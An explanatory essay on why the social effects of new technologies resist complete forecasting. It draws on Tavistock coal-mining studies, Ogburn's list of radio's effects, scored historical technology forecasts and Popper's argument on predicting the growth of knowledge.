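# Why the Social Effects of a New Technology Cannot Be Fully Listed in Advance

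## What is a socio-technical system, and how does a new machine disturb one?

The social effects of a technology are the changes in how people work, live together and govern themselves that follow when some of them start to make and use it. Scholars and governments have tried to forecast these effects since at least the 1930s, with mixed results. One explanation for the failed forecasts is that a new machine joins an arrangement of people, jobs, rules and other machines that all depend on one another, so a change in one place sets off unplanned changes elsewhere. This explanation is relevant to preparing for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers disagree about whether a full list of effects is impossible or only hard to make. The idea of an interdependent arrangement of people and machines originated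 in British coal mines around 1950.

### The mines before and after the conveyor

In 1949 Britain's newly nationalised coal industry was mechanising, but productivity was not rising in step. Miners were leaving for factory jobs. Those who stayed were absent about 20 percent of the time, and disputes were frequent even though conditions of employment had improved. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled how the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, the London research body where he worked, began studying the problem. Ken Bamforth, a trainee there and a former miner, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported that crews on one seam, the Haighmoor, ran themselves with very little supervision, with low absence and high output. Trist went to see it. The paper the two men published in 1951 dealt with ordinary mechanised mining instead, because the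 regional coal board objected to any mention of the Haighmoor.

Trist and Bamforth compared that mining with the earlier hand work, in which a hewer and his mate commonly made their own contract with the colliery and worked a short stretch of coal face, with a boy to help move the coal. The group did the whole job, including getting the coal down, loading it and propping the roof. It set its own pace and needed little supervision. Trist and Bamforth called this "responsible autonomy".

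The longwall method replaved many short faces with a long one. In the County Durham workings that a Tavistock team later measured, a unit had two 80-yard faces on either side of a central tunnel, with conveyor belts to carry the coal away. The work followed a fixed cycle of three shifts. On the first, cuttermen undercut the coal with electrical machines, scufflers cleared out the cut, and a driller prepared the coal to be blasted from the face. On the second, fillers shovelled the coal on to the conveyor and set roof supports as they went. On the third, pullers moved the conveyors and the steel supports forward while stonemen extended the tunnels. A shift could start properly only if the one before it had finished its work.

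Skills narrowed, because a man who had once done every part of the job now worked only as a filler, a puller or a cutterman, on the shifts for that task. Pay was also divided by task. Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Alternative Work Organizations*, described a typical face on which 38 men formed 14 groups, each with its own paynote (a pay sheet whose total the group shared). Management paid cuttermen by the yard, so they lost no pay by leaving some of the coal for the fillers to dig out. The fillers cared about tons filled and did not worry much about how their roof supports would hamper the pullers. The pullers left old supports in the track that the cutting machine would need.

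The men in each group trusted one another and shared their earnings, but they were suspicious of the other groups because all 14 drew on the same wage budget. Yet they had little reason to complain about the mess other groups left, because management paid extra for clearing it up. Trist and colleagues called this pattern "the institution of made work". They found that about 32 percent of all time at the face went on work outside the main cycle. Of that, 7 points had unavoidable causes, and the other 25 went on work that one group had created for another. Nobody had designed the pattern, and the men were largely unaware that they were keeping it going.

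No crew was in charge of the whole cycle, so officials had to coordinate it. The deputies, who were the first-line supervisors, spent their shifts dealing with breakdowns and arguing about what needed doing and what it was worth, with 170 separate items to settle on the price list. The night shift was supposed to be for maintenance and development, but the official in charge took men off repairs to finish faces that had fallen behind. As repairs slipped, the haulage that carried coal away from the face worked less well, and the interruptions put the faces further behind. The way a colliery wrote its pay sheets and the condition of its machinery therefore affected each other, which would be hard to spot by looking at a conveyor.

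Absence and health are part of the same chain of effects. When the roof was broken, the pullers suffered most, and they could not swap places with anyone, so their only relief was to stay at home. Men on this face missed 20 percent of their possible shifts: 8.9 percent through sickness and similar causes, 6.8 percent through accidents and 4.3 percent without giving a reason. The filling shift ended behind schedule in 69 percent of cycles. The managers saw nothing odd in any of this and had recommended the seam to the researchers as a very normal one.

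The evidence for the before-and-after comparison is weaker than the rest. The Tavistock researchers could observe mechanised coal faces directly, but for the earlier hand-worked faces they relied on the accounts of miners, including Bamforth, and people may remember an older way of working fondly. The researchers could, however, test whether the machinery made these results unavoidable.

### Two crews with the same machines

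Officials on the regional board had told Trist that self-governing crews might do well on short faces like the Haighmoor's but could not work a longwall. But in Durham, Trist and his colleagues found self-governing crews already working longwalls. Miners called this composite working, and the researchers traced it to the tradition of the hand-worked pits, where men shared one task and one paynote.

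The team compared a composite face with the conventional one described above. Both were in the same seam, at neighbouring pits in north-west Durham, with the same cutting technology, similar haulage and the same jobs to fill. According to McLennan's summary in *British Coal Industries*, management was mainly responsible for co-ordination on the conventional face, while on the composite face each shift was responsible for carrying the cycle forward from wherever it stood. The 41 composite miners could each do several jobs, rotated among them by rules they made themselves, and split their pay equally.

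| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pay groups | 14 | 1 |
| Main tasks per man (average) | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Face time spent outside the main cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Cycles ahead of schedule after the filling shift | 0% | 22% |
| Weeks worked without losing a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Absence, all causes | 20.0% | 8.2% |
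| Absence through accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Absence without a reason | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The effects on management were just as large. The colliery manager remarked, "I don't know that I have these faces in my pit". The number of pay items fell from 170 to seven. Deputies no longer had to coerce or bargain, and several felt at first that their jobs had vanished. One of the three overmen, the officials above the deputies, was no longer needed. The night shift went back to maintenance, which removed almost all the interruptions from outside the face.

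The raw tonnage overstates the composite crew's advantage, because its coal was 26 inches thick and the conventional crew's was 21, though the composite crew's coal had more stone mixed in. The researchers therefore judged each face against its own estimated potential and made full allowance for the poorer haulage on the conventional face. On that measure, the composite crew did about a fifth better. Trist later put the advantage at 25 percent and called the two faces similar in every respect, which were stronger claims than those in the original report. In that report, Trist and colleagues said they had established the direction of the difference but possibly not its size. They had studied one face of each kind, and they expected the best conventional faces to outperform the worst composite ones.

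Some of the gap might be due to pay or team selection rather than job rotation. The composite miners had picked their own team and had a different pay system, in which 42 percent of possible earnings depended on the output of the whole crew.

A second comparison, between the same composite crew and another on an adjacent face in the same pit, deals with much of this worry. The two crews had the same technology, the same pay agreement and the same sort of men, again self-selected. The first crew went on rotating jobs, but the neighbouring crew had drifted closer to the conventional pattern, with each man keeping mostly to one job and one place. In easy conditions, the rotating crew got out only 2 or 3 percent more of the available coal. Then the seam thinned, the stone increased and the workload rose steeply. One-day absences doubled in the neighbouring crew but hardly changed in the rotating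 crew. Pay and self-selection cannot explain that difference, although the comparison covers only two crews.

Trist also reported a case from the East Midlands in which changes in pay broke up self-governing crews. Groups of 20 to 25 men, each with several skills, had been running a new system of continuous mining, with equal pay and high output. The union then negotiated special rates for the operators of new equipment, and other classes of worker then received bonuses too. Within a year or two, the conventional system was back.

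### The system and the determinist view of it

A socio-technical system is a set of machines and people, with their roles, rules and values, in which each part shapes how the others work. Trist proposed the term for workplaces, and the philosopher Günter Ropohl extended it to technology in general. *Philosophy of Socio-Technical Systems* (Ropohl, 1999) describes any system by four sets: its attributes *A*, the functions *F* that link them and turn inputs into outputs, its parts *K*, and the relations *P* between those parts.

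*S* = {*A*, *F*, *K*, *P*}

On this account, the relations matter as much as the parts, and a system's structure determines what it does. The Durham faces fit this scheme well. Both had almost the same parts (*K*), namely cutters, conveyors, props and a set of jobs to fill. They differed in their relations (*P*), which include who shares pay with whom and who may pick up whose task. Their output (*F*), the coal each shift produced, differed with these relations.

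People and technology influence each other in such a system. Ropohl writes that "every invention is an intervention" and gives the example of the pocket calculator. Taking a square root used to be a skill that some people had, but the calculator moved that skill into an object, so anyone who owns one can now take a square root without having learnt how. Economic goals, culture and government, in turn, shape which devices engineers build and what they intend them for. In the mines, the crews' habits affected the machines too. The conventional crew's habits left the haulage in poor repair, while the composite crew's habits kept it in good repair.

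Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, and that work, institutions and habits of mind have to follow. Ropohl reports that labour studies long took this for granted. Trist says the engineers did too. They designed whatever organisation a machine seemed to require and assumed that better pay or kinder management could make up for any harm to the workers. Trist concluded from the Haighmoor that "the technological imperative could be disobeyed".

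The Durham evidence seems to refute the strong form of determinism for the longwall, but a weaker form survives. The composite miners still worked three shifts like everyone else, because the arrangements for winding coal up the shaft fixed which tasks could be done when, and cutting still had to come before filling. Later machinery may have left miners less choice. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, argue that British miners kept a good deal of group autonomy through a series of new technologies and changed payment systems, and lost it for good only when management introduced full automation, with surveillance that let managers see how the work was being done. How much choice a machine leaves to the people around it therefore seems to depend on the machine, and has to be judged case by case.

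The American sociologist William F. Ogburn, who studied the social effects of inventions from the 1920s to the 1950s, reached a similar view. Critics often called him a determinist, and he did write that technology is likely to determine what people do. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010), a history of his work, reports that he came to speak of a continuum between inevitability and choice, with a technology making some outcomes more probable.

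Even when people have a choice, they may not take it or keep to it. Mumford, in *Socio-Technical Design*, a history of attempts to plan machines and jobs together, finds that many companies tried to do so in the 1970s and that few of the schemes lasted; managers found bureaucracy safer. Contrary to determinism, then, even a good engineer could not have forecast the effects of the longwall from the machine's design alone. A forecaster would also have needed to know which way of working the owners and miners would settle on, and whether a pay negotiation some years later would undo it.

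The Durham measurements come from crews of about forty men. Trist thought the idea of a socio-technical system also applied to whole organisations and to society, but his colleague Fred Emery wanted to reserve the term for organisations whose output depends directly on their equipment. Any discussion of transformative AI has to treat an entire society as a socio-technical system, an extension that the mining studies suggest but do not prove.

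### What counts as an effect

Ogburn, who with his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan once listed 150 effects of radio and related inventions, needed a way to sort them. One of the two main distinctions Godin finds in his work is between use and effect. Use is individual and begins when a person adopts an invention, while effects appear later, in organisations and shared habits. A single motorist driving through a city has no particular social effect, but when tens of thousands of cars meet at the same crossroads, there are injuries and then campaigns to reduce them. The size of the effect depends on how widespread the use is, which is one reason researchers can learn so little from a trial with a few users.

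Ogburn also distinguished direct effects from derivative ones. A direct effect is a change in what the makers or users of a technology do, caused by making or using it. A derivative effect, more often called an indirect effect, is a change caused by an earlier effect, often among people who neither make nor use the technology. In the mine, the filler's new routine was a direct effect and the neglected repairs on the night shift were an indirect one. Ogburn held that the indirect effects on social and political institutions are larger, take longer to arrive, and are much harder to trace. A single invention has many different effects, each of which can cause others, and several inventions affect any one institution at the same time. He also thought that each invention's share of the influence shrinks with each further step in the chain of effects.

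Neither distinction says how to tell an effect from something that would have happened anyway. Gilfillan supplied that part. For him the effect of an invention is what remains when one takes what people did with it and subtracts what they would have done without it, using its substitutes:

effect = (what people did with the invention) − (what they would have done with the substitutes)

Under this definition, not all of the 20 percent absence on the conventional face counts as an effect of the longwall. Absence on the composite face was 8.2 percent with much the same machinery, so the other 11.8 points are an effect of how the colliery organised and paid the men. Isolating the effect of the machinery itself would require a hand-worked face from the same years, in similar coal, which the Durham comparison did not include. Absence there might have been 8 percent, or perhaps 15. Gilfillan's rule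 also doubles the forecaster's work, because the forecaster must predict the world both with and without the invention.

An *unintended* effect is one that nobody responsible aimed for, whether or not they expected it. Road injuries are unintended because nobody builds or buys a car in order to crash it, even though everyone involved knows that some crashes will happen.

An *unforeseen* effect is one that the people deciding did not expect, whether or not they could have. Trist gives an example from an American coal mine in the 1970s, where management, union and researchers together set up a self-governing section on the British model. Output and safety improved. But when they tried to extend the scheme to the rest of the mine, they met resentment from the men who had been outside it, which neither the joint committee nor the research team had expected. They probably could have foreseen it,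 since people often resent a selected group that enjoys privileges they lack.

An *unforeseeable* effect is one that nobody could have predicted from the knowledge available when the decision was made. The same mine provides a near example. By Trist's account, the resentment became acute through an accident of timing when the mine expanded and opened a second self-governing section. Some experienced men bid for places on it but withdrew at the last moment to stay with a foreman they liked, who soon left them. Inexperienced recruits got the places, and with them the top rate of pay. No seniority rule had been broken, but the issue split the union. The planners of the first section could have predicted trouble over privileges, but not this particular quarrel, because they could not have known about those bids or that foreman.

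Whether a list of effects can be complete therefore depends on how specific its entries must be. For making decisions, a complete list is one made in advance that names every important effect specifically enough to act on, without burying it among false entries. If entries could be vague, the list would be easy to write. "Relations between miners will change" would have been a true forecast about the longwall, but nobody could have acted on it. The list would also be easy to write if it could contain any number of false entries, because a forecaster could write down ten thousand possibilities that included the real effects.

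A more useful entry for a colliery would have been: "If management pays each task separately, the groups will make work for one another that takes up perhaps a quarter of their time. Officials will take men off repairs to cover the delays, and the haulage will deteriorate. A crew with a single paynote will avoid most of these problems." This entry includes the people affected, how the effects come about, their rough size, the condition they depend on and an alternative for comparison. A complete list would need an entry like this for every important effect, direct and indirect, and somebody would have to judge which effects were important. The managers of the conventional seam would have struggled to write this entry even afterwards, because they had come to see the delays as normal in a mine.

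## How well have people foreseen the social effects of new technologies?

In 1933, Ogburn and Gilfillan published a list of the effects of radio, an early attempt to write down all the effects of one invention on a society. The list appeared in *Recent Social Trends*, a survey of American life by a committee that President Hoover had set up. It has 150 entries under eleven headings and covers radio telegraphs and telephones as well as broadcasting. Godin reprints it in full.

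| Heading | Entries | One of the effects listed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity and diffusion | 12 | Regional cultures become less distinct |
| Recreation and entertainment | 14 | Contraltos gain on sopranos, because their voices transmit better |
| Transportation | 10 | Radio beams keep aviators on course |
| Education | 18 | Lectures reach people outside the colleges |
| Dissemination of information | 10 | Farmers hear market reports and get better sales |
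| Religion | 6 | Less able preachers lose heart, "it is said" |
| Industry and business | 18 | The phonograph business declines |
| Occupations | 5 | New jobs appear, such as announcer |
| Government and politics | 25 | The political mass meeting matters less |
| Other inventions | 12 | Vacuum tubes find uses in elevators and train controls |
| Miscellaneous | 20 | Suburbs perhaps grow "a little" |

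Nearly all the effects on Ogburn and Gilfillan's list had already happened. Americans had been listening to broadcasts for more than a decade, and most of the entries describe what farmers, churches and politicians were already doing with radio. Only a handful describe possible future effects, such as small newspapers sent by radio facsimile, which Ogburn and Gilfillan called "an experiment yet", or draw on early trials, such as killing insects with short waves. The list is therefore weak evidence about foresight. It is better evidence of how much two attentive sociologists could see a dozen years after broadcasting began, which ought to be easier than predicting the effects beforehand.

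In 1947, Ogburn did not know how much use publishers would make of the facsimile newspaper, as he wrote in a passage that Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist* reprints. An ordinary printed newspaper was a cheap substitute, although it reached farmers late.

Few of the entries are specific enough to act on. Some, such as "Newspaper advertising affected", do not say whether the thing affected rose or fell. Hardly any give a size, and the main exception is the 200,000 people who had found work through radio. Ogburn and Gilfillan also did not rank the effects, so radio's effect on contraltos gets as much space as the government's new job of regulating the airwaves.

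Ogburn and Gilfillan's list leaves out several of radio's largest later effects. In entry 101 they call radio "a democratizing agency", because a politician's speech now had to suit many sorts of listener at once. In the year the list was published, Germany's new Nazi government took control of broadcasting and put a cheap receiver on sale so that its propaganda would reach every home. Ogburn and Gilfillan mention censorship and nationalist propaganda, but they have no entry for a single party taking over the airwaves. They also omit radar, which finds aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them and which air forces were relying on by 1940. They credit radio with the vacuum tube but don't mention electronic computers, which engineers were building out of thousands of these tubes about a dozen years later. Radar and computers count as omissions even though they are separate inventions, because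 Ogburn and Gilfillan included other inventions among radio's effects, under their own heading.

### Ogburn's forecasts of 1937 and 1946

Ogburn did not think anyone could produce a full list. In 1937 he directed *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a US government report on how new inventions might change living and working conditions over the next 10 to 25 years. According to Godin, Ogburn wrote there that technology's social effects were so many and so extensive that they were "impossible to calculate". But he also wrote that year that "some approximations can undoubtedly be made", and he had two reasons for thinking so.

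One was that inventions are slow to reach the public. He and Gilfillan had put the median delay between an invention's origin and its commercial readiness at 33 years. Most of the inventions that would change American institutions over the next generation therefore already existed, and a forecaster could examine them.

The other was what Ogburn called convergence, meaning that several inventions often change an institution in the same direction. Suppose that cars, telephones and radios all make it easier to live outside a city. A forecaster can then be fairly confident that suburbs will grow, even if one of the three turns out to have little effect.

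Convergence helps more in predicting the direction of a change than its size. Ogburn admitted that a forecaster could sometimes identify a tendency easily without knowing whether it would be significant or negligible, and that an opposing influence might cancel it. Many inventions also fail before they have any social effect, because of technical faults, high costs, cheap substitutes, regulation or public dislike.

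Ogburn's book *The Social Effects of Aviation*, written with Jean Adams and Gilfillan, came out in 1946. The sociologist Daniel Bell, quoted in Caslon Analytics' *forecasting*, counted 21 areas of life in which Ogburn had looked for effects, including religion, crime and marketing. Bell was astonished by the forecast that aviation would probably reduce the number of births slightly. Some families had put off having a child to afford a car, and Ogburn expected others to do the same to buy and run an aeroplane.

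Ogburn's forecast failed because ordinary families never bought aeroplanes in large numbers, so the supposed cause was absent. The steep rise in American births after 1946 does not by itself show that he was wrong. Under Gilfillan's rule, the comparison should be with a country without aeroplanes, where births might conceivably have risen even faster.

Others who reasoned from the car made the same mistake. Charles Coolidge Parlin, a market researcher, had correctly forecast that many American car makers would merge or fail. Before the war, Time reported his "conservative" prediction of 250,000 privately owned planes in ten years and 1,000,000 in fifteen, a number the United States has never reached.

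Ogburn looks restrained by comparison. Dominick Pisano, a curator at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, argues in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight* that Ogburn made a number of insightful predictions, and that they were sober because he looked at what ordinary people thought and felt and discounted what the industry's promoters believed. That may well be true of the book as a whole, but the forecast about births depended on a chain of steps and, despite its cautious wording ("probably", "slightly"), failed when the first step did.

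### What people expected of the telephone

For his 1983 book *Forecasting the Telephone*, Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected predictions made about the telephone while it was new and compared them with what happened. Book and Frontani (2002) describe his findings in *Forecasting the Internet*. Most of the predictions concerned when telephones would be available, how people might use them, side effects, links with other technologies, and social goals the telephone might serve. Few were based on market analysis. Pool found it hard to say what distinguished the better forecasters, but the best forecasts came from people who considered the technology and its market together.

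Alexander Graham Bell, who held the first US patent for the telephone, described a telephone network in an 1878 letter to the backers of a British telephone company. Wires would run from homes, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them. This was both a technical design and a business plan, and telephone companies later built something very like it.

Forecasters who considered the market could still be wrong. In 1878, Sir William Preece of the British Post Office reasoned that Americans needed telephones because they were short of servants, whereas Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. This was a sensible description of Britain and America at the time, but Preece wrongly assumed that the supply of cheap messengers and the uses people would find for a telephone would not change.

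Elon University's *1870s – 1940s: Telephone* quotes two predictions by John J. Carty, an engineer with the American telephone company AT&T. In 1891 Carty correctly saw wireless telephones as an interesting possibility. He also thought that a world telephone system would oblige people to adopt a common language and would join them "into one brotherhood". His expert knowledge of telephones helped him little in predicting their effect on international relations.

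Many of the social predictions that Pool recorded now seem perceptive. People said telephones would take business from the post, change political campaigning, weaken the art of writing, and let people move out of cities and work more flexibly. They also said telephones would spread world peace. Some thought the telephone would help criminals, and others thought it would help the police. The few who expected it to end crime altogether were journalists and reformers, not telephone engineers or police experts.

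Together, these predictions cover much of what happened. But nobody in 1880 could have used them as a list of what was coming, because the true forecasts were mixed with false and conflicting ones, and readers had no reliable way to tell them apart.

Elon University also notes that people later made nearly the same predictions about the internet. Book and Frontani gathered 244 predictions published between 1993 and 1995, mainly in *The New York Times*, *Wired* and other newspapers and magazines. The themes included a smaller and more democratic world, new ways of working, better schools and threats to privacy. If people attach much the same hopes and fears to each new means of communication, a forecaster can learn something about communication in general from those hopes and fears, but very little about how the internet would differ from the telephone.

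### The scored record

Anecdotes are a poor guide to how often forecasters are right, partly because some of the best ones are false. Histories of the telephone often quote a made-up memo, dated 1876, in which a committee at Western Union, the telegraph company, dismisses Bell's device as hardly more than a toy. Wondermark's *True Stuff* searched newspapers of the period and later documents and found no trace of the memo's wording up to 1950. The supposed recipient, Chauncey Depew, was a railway lawyer who did not join Western Union's board until 1881.

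A fairer test is to collect many forecasts and score them all. Wise (1976) did this in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* for predictions Americans made in that period. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Forecasts that things would stay the same were about as accurate as forecasts of change. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it. Book and Frontani mention another study, in which high school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to anticipate whether a technology would succeed.

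Wise also found that people had predicted the effects of technologies significantly less accurately than the technologies themselves. Part of this gap may be simple arithmetic. Leaving aside effects that come about in some other way, a forecast effect can happen only if the machine arrives first:

P(effect) = P(machine arrives) × P(effect follows, if the machine arrives)

Suppose that 45 percent of the machines in a set of forecasts arrive, and that the forecasters are right about the effects of 60 percent of those. Only 27 percent of the forecast effects will happen, even though the forecasters understood society better than engineering. Ogburn's forecast about births and aeroplanes failed because the machine it relied on did not arrive. To find out whether effects are inherently harder to foresee, one would have to look only at machines that arrived.

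The historian Jill Lepore came close to doing this when she reread a book of forecasts from 1968. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes her conclusion that most of the expected machines now exist and that most have had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated". J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, for example, correctly predicted that people would send pictures and text and control distant computers almost as widely as they used the telephone. He then wrote, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess." Lepore did not score the forecasts one by one, so her conclusion is a well-informed impression, but it suggests that the arithmetic cannot explain the whole gap. She thought that Pool, who had contributed to the book fifteen years before his telephone study appeared, was among the more prescient forecasters.

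The best-known set of scored forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge them. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight experts from industry and universities each rated every forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that seemed inexplicably wrong. A rating of 3 meant "not yet". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

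About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. Cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers received the highest ratings. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the lowest rated. Bell Labs' summary of the study, also called *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, lists nine fields of forecasts, including health, materials, defence, aerospace and the environment. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, but no more than about half were correct in any other field.

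Wise's figure and Albright's are both a little under half, but they measure different things. Wise gave credit for predictions that were still being fulfilled, whereas Albright's panel could mark a late arrival as "not yet". Nearly all of Albright's 100 forecasts were about technologies, so even the 80 percent doesn't measure how well people foresaw social effects. A reader in 1967 who believed that businesses would use computers everywhere would still have had to work out what would happen to typists, bank clerks and their managers.

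Muehlhauser, who studied the record of long-range forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out other difficulties. Nobody asked a comparison group in 1967 how likely these innovations seemed, so we can't tell whether a correct forecast was brilliant or obvious. Some forecasts were also too vague to judge, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The judges differed greatly on how many forecasts had come true.

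Muehlhauser showed that Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind their 100 forecasts. That might have been loose phrasing, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and called them even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That range of odds, from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1, means probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If the innovations in the main list were more likely than that, Kahn and Wiener must have thought each had a better than 83 percent chance, but fewer than half came true.

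How accurate forecasts appear can depend heavily on whose forecasts are chosen and who marks them. *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, a summary in The Wilson Quarterly of an article by Paul Crabtree, reports that about 80 percent of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* were at least partly right. Wells foresaw motorways, and he also foresaw that better transport would merge the cities between Boston and Washington into one urban region, which shows that social effects can sometimes be predicted. But "at least partly right" is a generous standard, and Wells's record is not typical, because he is one of the most celebrated forecasters of his time.

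Strict marking can give a forecaster a much lower score. In *futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil a score of 7 percent, while Kurzweil judged more than three-quarters of his own predictions correct. The two men may not have counted the same predictions, but much of the gap is probably due to loose wording and to who marked them.

### What the better forecasts had in common

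Albright attributes the success of forecasts in computing and communication to trends that were already visible in 1967. Machines were becoming more capable and cheaper at a steady rate, and continued to do so for decades. Lower costs let more people experiment with the machines, and some of them found improvements that lowered costs again. Someone who noticed the trend could work out roughly what would become affordable and when, without knowing which company would build it or how.

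Extending a trend works much less well for people's behaviour. *What we got wrong*, a review of forecasting errors by the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), cites a 1983 article on the future of marriage. Its writer observed how fast American wives aged 25 to 44 had been entering paid work since 1960. At that pace, they would have matched the 97.1 percent rate of married men within fifteen years, but they did not. A fall in the price of computing can help cause another, but each wife who takes a job leaves fewer who could still take one, and those still at home may have stronger reasons to stay there.

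Even in communications, a forecaster could badly misjudge how many people would want a product. According to Caslon Analytics, the consultants McKinsey predicted in 1981 that the United States would have fewer than a million mobile phone users in 2001. It had about 130 million. The number of users largely determines the social effects, and a million mobile phones would have been a convenience for executives. The error is therefore a reason to take Pool's advice about markets seriously.

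Kahn and Wiener thought that forecasters could plan further ahead for broad trends that depend on large numbers of people than for events that depend on a particular sequence of circumstances. The quarrel at Trist's American mine depended on such a sequence. But broad forecasts are often less useful to managers and legislators.

It is less clear whether knowing a subject well helps. Luu found that accurate futurists had studied specific subjects in depth, and thought the same was true of the successful forecasters in Philip Tetlock's studies of prediction, who also understood the limits of their data. Wise found no advantage for specialists. Both findings could hold if accuracy depends on the work a person does on a particular question rather than the field of their degree. Carty had the right credentials for predicting wireless telephones but apparently did no comparable work on the causes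 of war. This explanation is plausible but not established, since Luu compared only a small number of well-known people.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972 the US Congress tried to make such work routine by creating the Office of Technology Assessment, whose analysts answered to the Technology Assessment Board, a group of senators and representatives. Assessment was supposed to be more than forecasting. A bibliography from NIST, the US standards agency, quotes an engineering committee's definition of it as research that "discloses the benefits and risks to society" of alternative ways of developing a technology. In 1976 the board held a hearing on who else was doing this research, published as *Technology Assessment Activities in the Industrial, Academic, and Governmental Communities*. The hearing opened with evidence from the President's science adviser.

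A typical report from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), published in 1982, covered information technology and education. It combined case studies of computers in use with chapters on the institutions they might affect and the training people would need. This is much closer to the method Pool recommended than to Ogburn and Gilfillan's 150 entries, because the analysts studied one technology in one setting and asked what Congress might do about it.

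Accuracy may not be the best test of such reports. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that accuracy is desirable but that a forecast can succeed without it. A comparison of alternative policies is also hard to score, because the country adopts only one of them and nobody sees how the others would have turned out. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995.

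## Is a complete list impossible in principle?

Forecasters' poor record does not prove that a complete list is impossible. Kahn and Wiener might have done better if they had been less confident, and Ogburn if he had guessed better who would buy aeroplanes. To show that nobody could write a complete list, a critic needs an argument that applies even to an ideal forecaster. The philosopher Karl Popper thought he had one. He directed it at grand theories of history, especially Marx's, but it also applies to a list of a machine's effects.

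### Popper on future knowledge

Popper (1972), in *La miseria del historicismo*, the Spanish edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*, set out the argument in a preface he had written in 1957. It has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
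4. So no theory of history can do what theoretical physics does and serve as a basis for prediction.
5. So historicism, Popper's name for the search for laws of history that would allow such predictions, has a mistaken aim.

*Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”* (McDonough, 2021) gives a standard example, Malthus, who reasoned from the resources and population growth of his day that mass starvation would soon be inevitable. He could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births.

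The argument depends mainly on step 2. Popper's simple case for it was that if knowledge grows, people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. He thought this was sound but not a proof, and he referred readers to a longer argument that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Suppose a research institute tries to work out today which theorem it will prove next year, and how. If it succeeds, it has already proved the theorem, and next year's result must be a different one. If the calculation takes a year, the answer comes too late to be a prediction. Popper extended the point to groups of predictors that forecast one another, and so to whole societies.

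A machine that reasons much faster than people would not solve this problem. It could perhaps forecast what people would have discovered without it, but once they used it, they would also need to forecast the machine's own future results.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the logic is empty. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later and do not know now, so by definition nobody knows any of it now. A professor could just as truly tell a class that they cannot know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know, but that would not prove that the exam contains any such questions. The objection is correct but does little damage to Popper's argument. To get from the definition to a claim about history, he only has to add that people will keep discovering important things that nobody expected, which the critic would bet on too. His argument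 therefore depends on a very well supported factual premise and is not the strictly logical proof he thought it was.

Another objection is that knowledge sometimes grows at a predictable rate, as it did in computing. Discoveries are also less haphazard than they look. According to Godin, Ogburn listed 148 inventions and found that two or more people had independently come up with many of them. He took this as a sign that an invention comes when the surrounding culture has the materials for it. He thought some other mathematician would have discovered the calculus if neither Newton nor Leibniz had lived.

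According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper answered that a trend, unlike a universal law, can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. He did not deny that trends can be useful in practice, and the trend in computing lasted long enough to be worth relying on. A better answer is that a trend shows how much progress to expect but not what that progress will consist of. Someone in 1660 might have been certain that mathematics was about to advance, and even that somebody would soon find a general method for calculating areas and tangents. But without the method itself, that person could hardly have said which parts of physics it would make possible.

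Mises Wire mentions one intermediate case, in which people at the start of the twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to build a set. A rough idea like that is enough to list some effects, such as families spending their evenings at home in front of a screen.

McDonough defends Popper's argument in part. He thinks it defeats theories that claim to be scientific, as Marx's did, because they depend on the science of their day. He thinks it does not defeat the theory of Oswald Spengler, who claimed to grasp the rise and decline of civilisations by intuition. This exception does not help a planner, who could not check such an intuition or turn it into an entry on a list.

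Popper himself set limits to the argument. It excludes the prediction of events only so far as new knowledge may influence them, and it leaves room for predictions that certain events will follow under certain conditions. Most scientific predictions have that conditional form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his account of how scientists get from them to a flat statement about the future:

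conditional prediction + evidence that the condition holds = unconditional prediction

Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated, hardly changes and repeats its movements. Society has none of these properties. The useful entry about the longwall, though, was conditional on how management paid the men. Popper's argument does not rule out such an entry, and foreseeing the trouble at Durham required no scientific discovery. With radio, by contrast, Ogburn and Gilfillan might have guessed in 1933 that vacuum tubes would one day do arithmetic, but they could not have had good grounds for predicting how calculating machines built from them would affect clerks' jobs.

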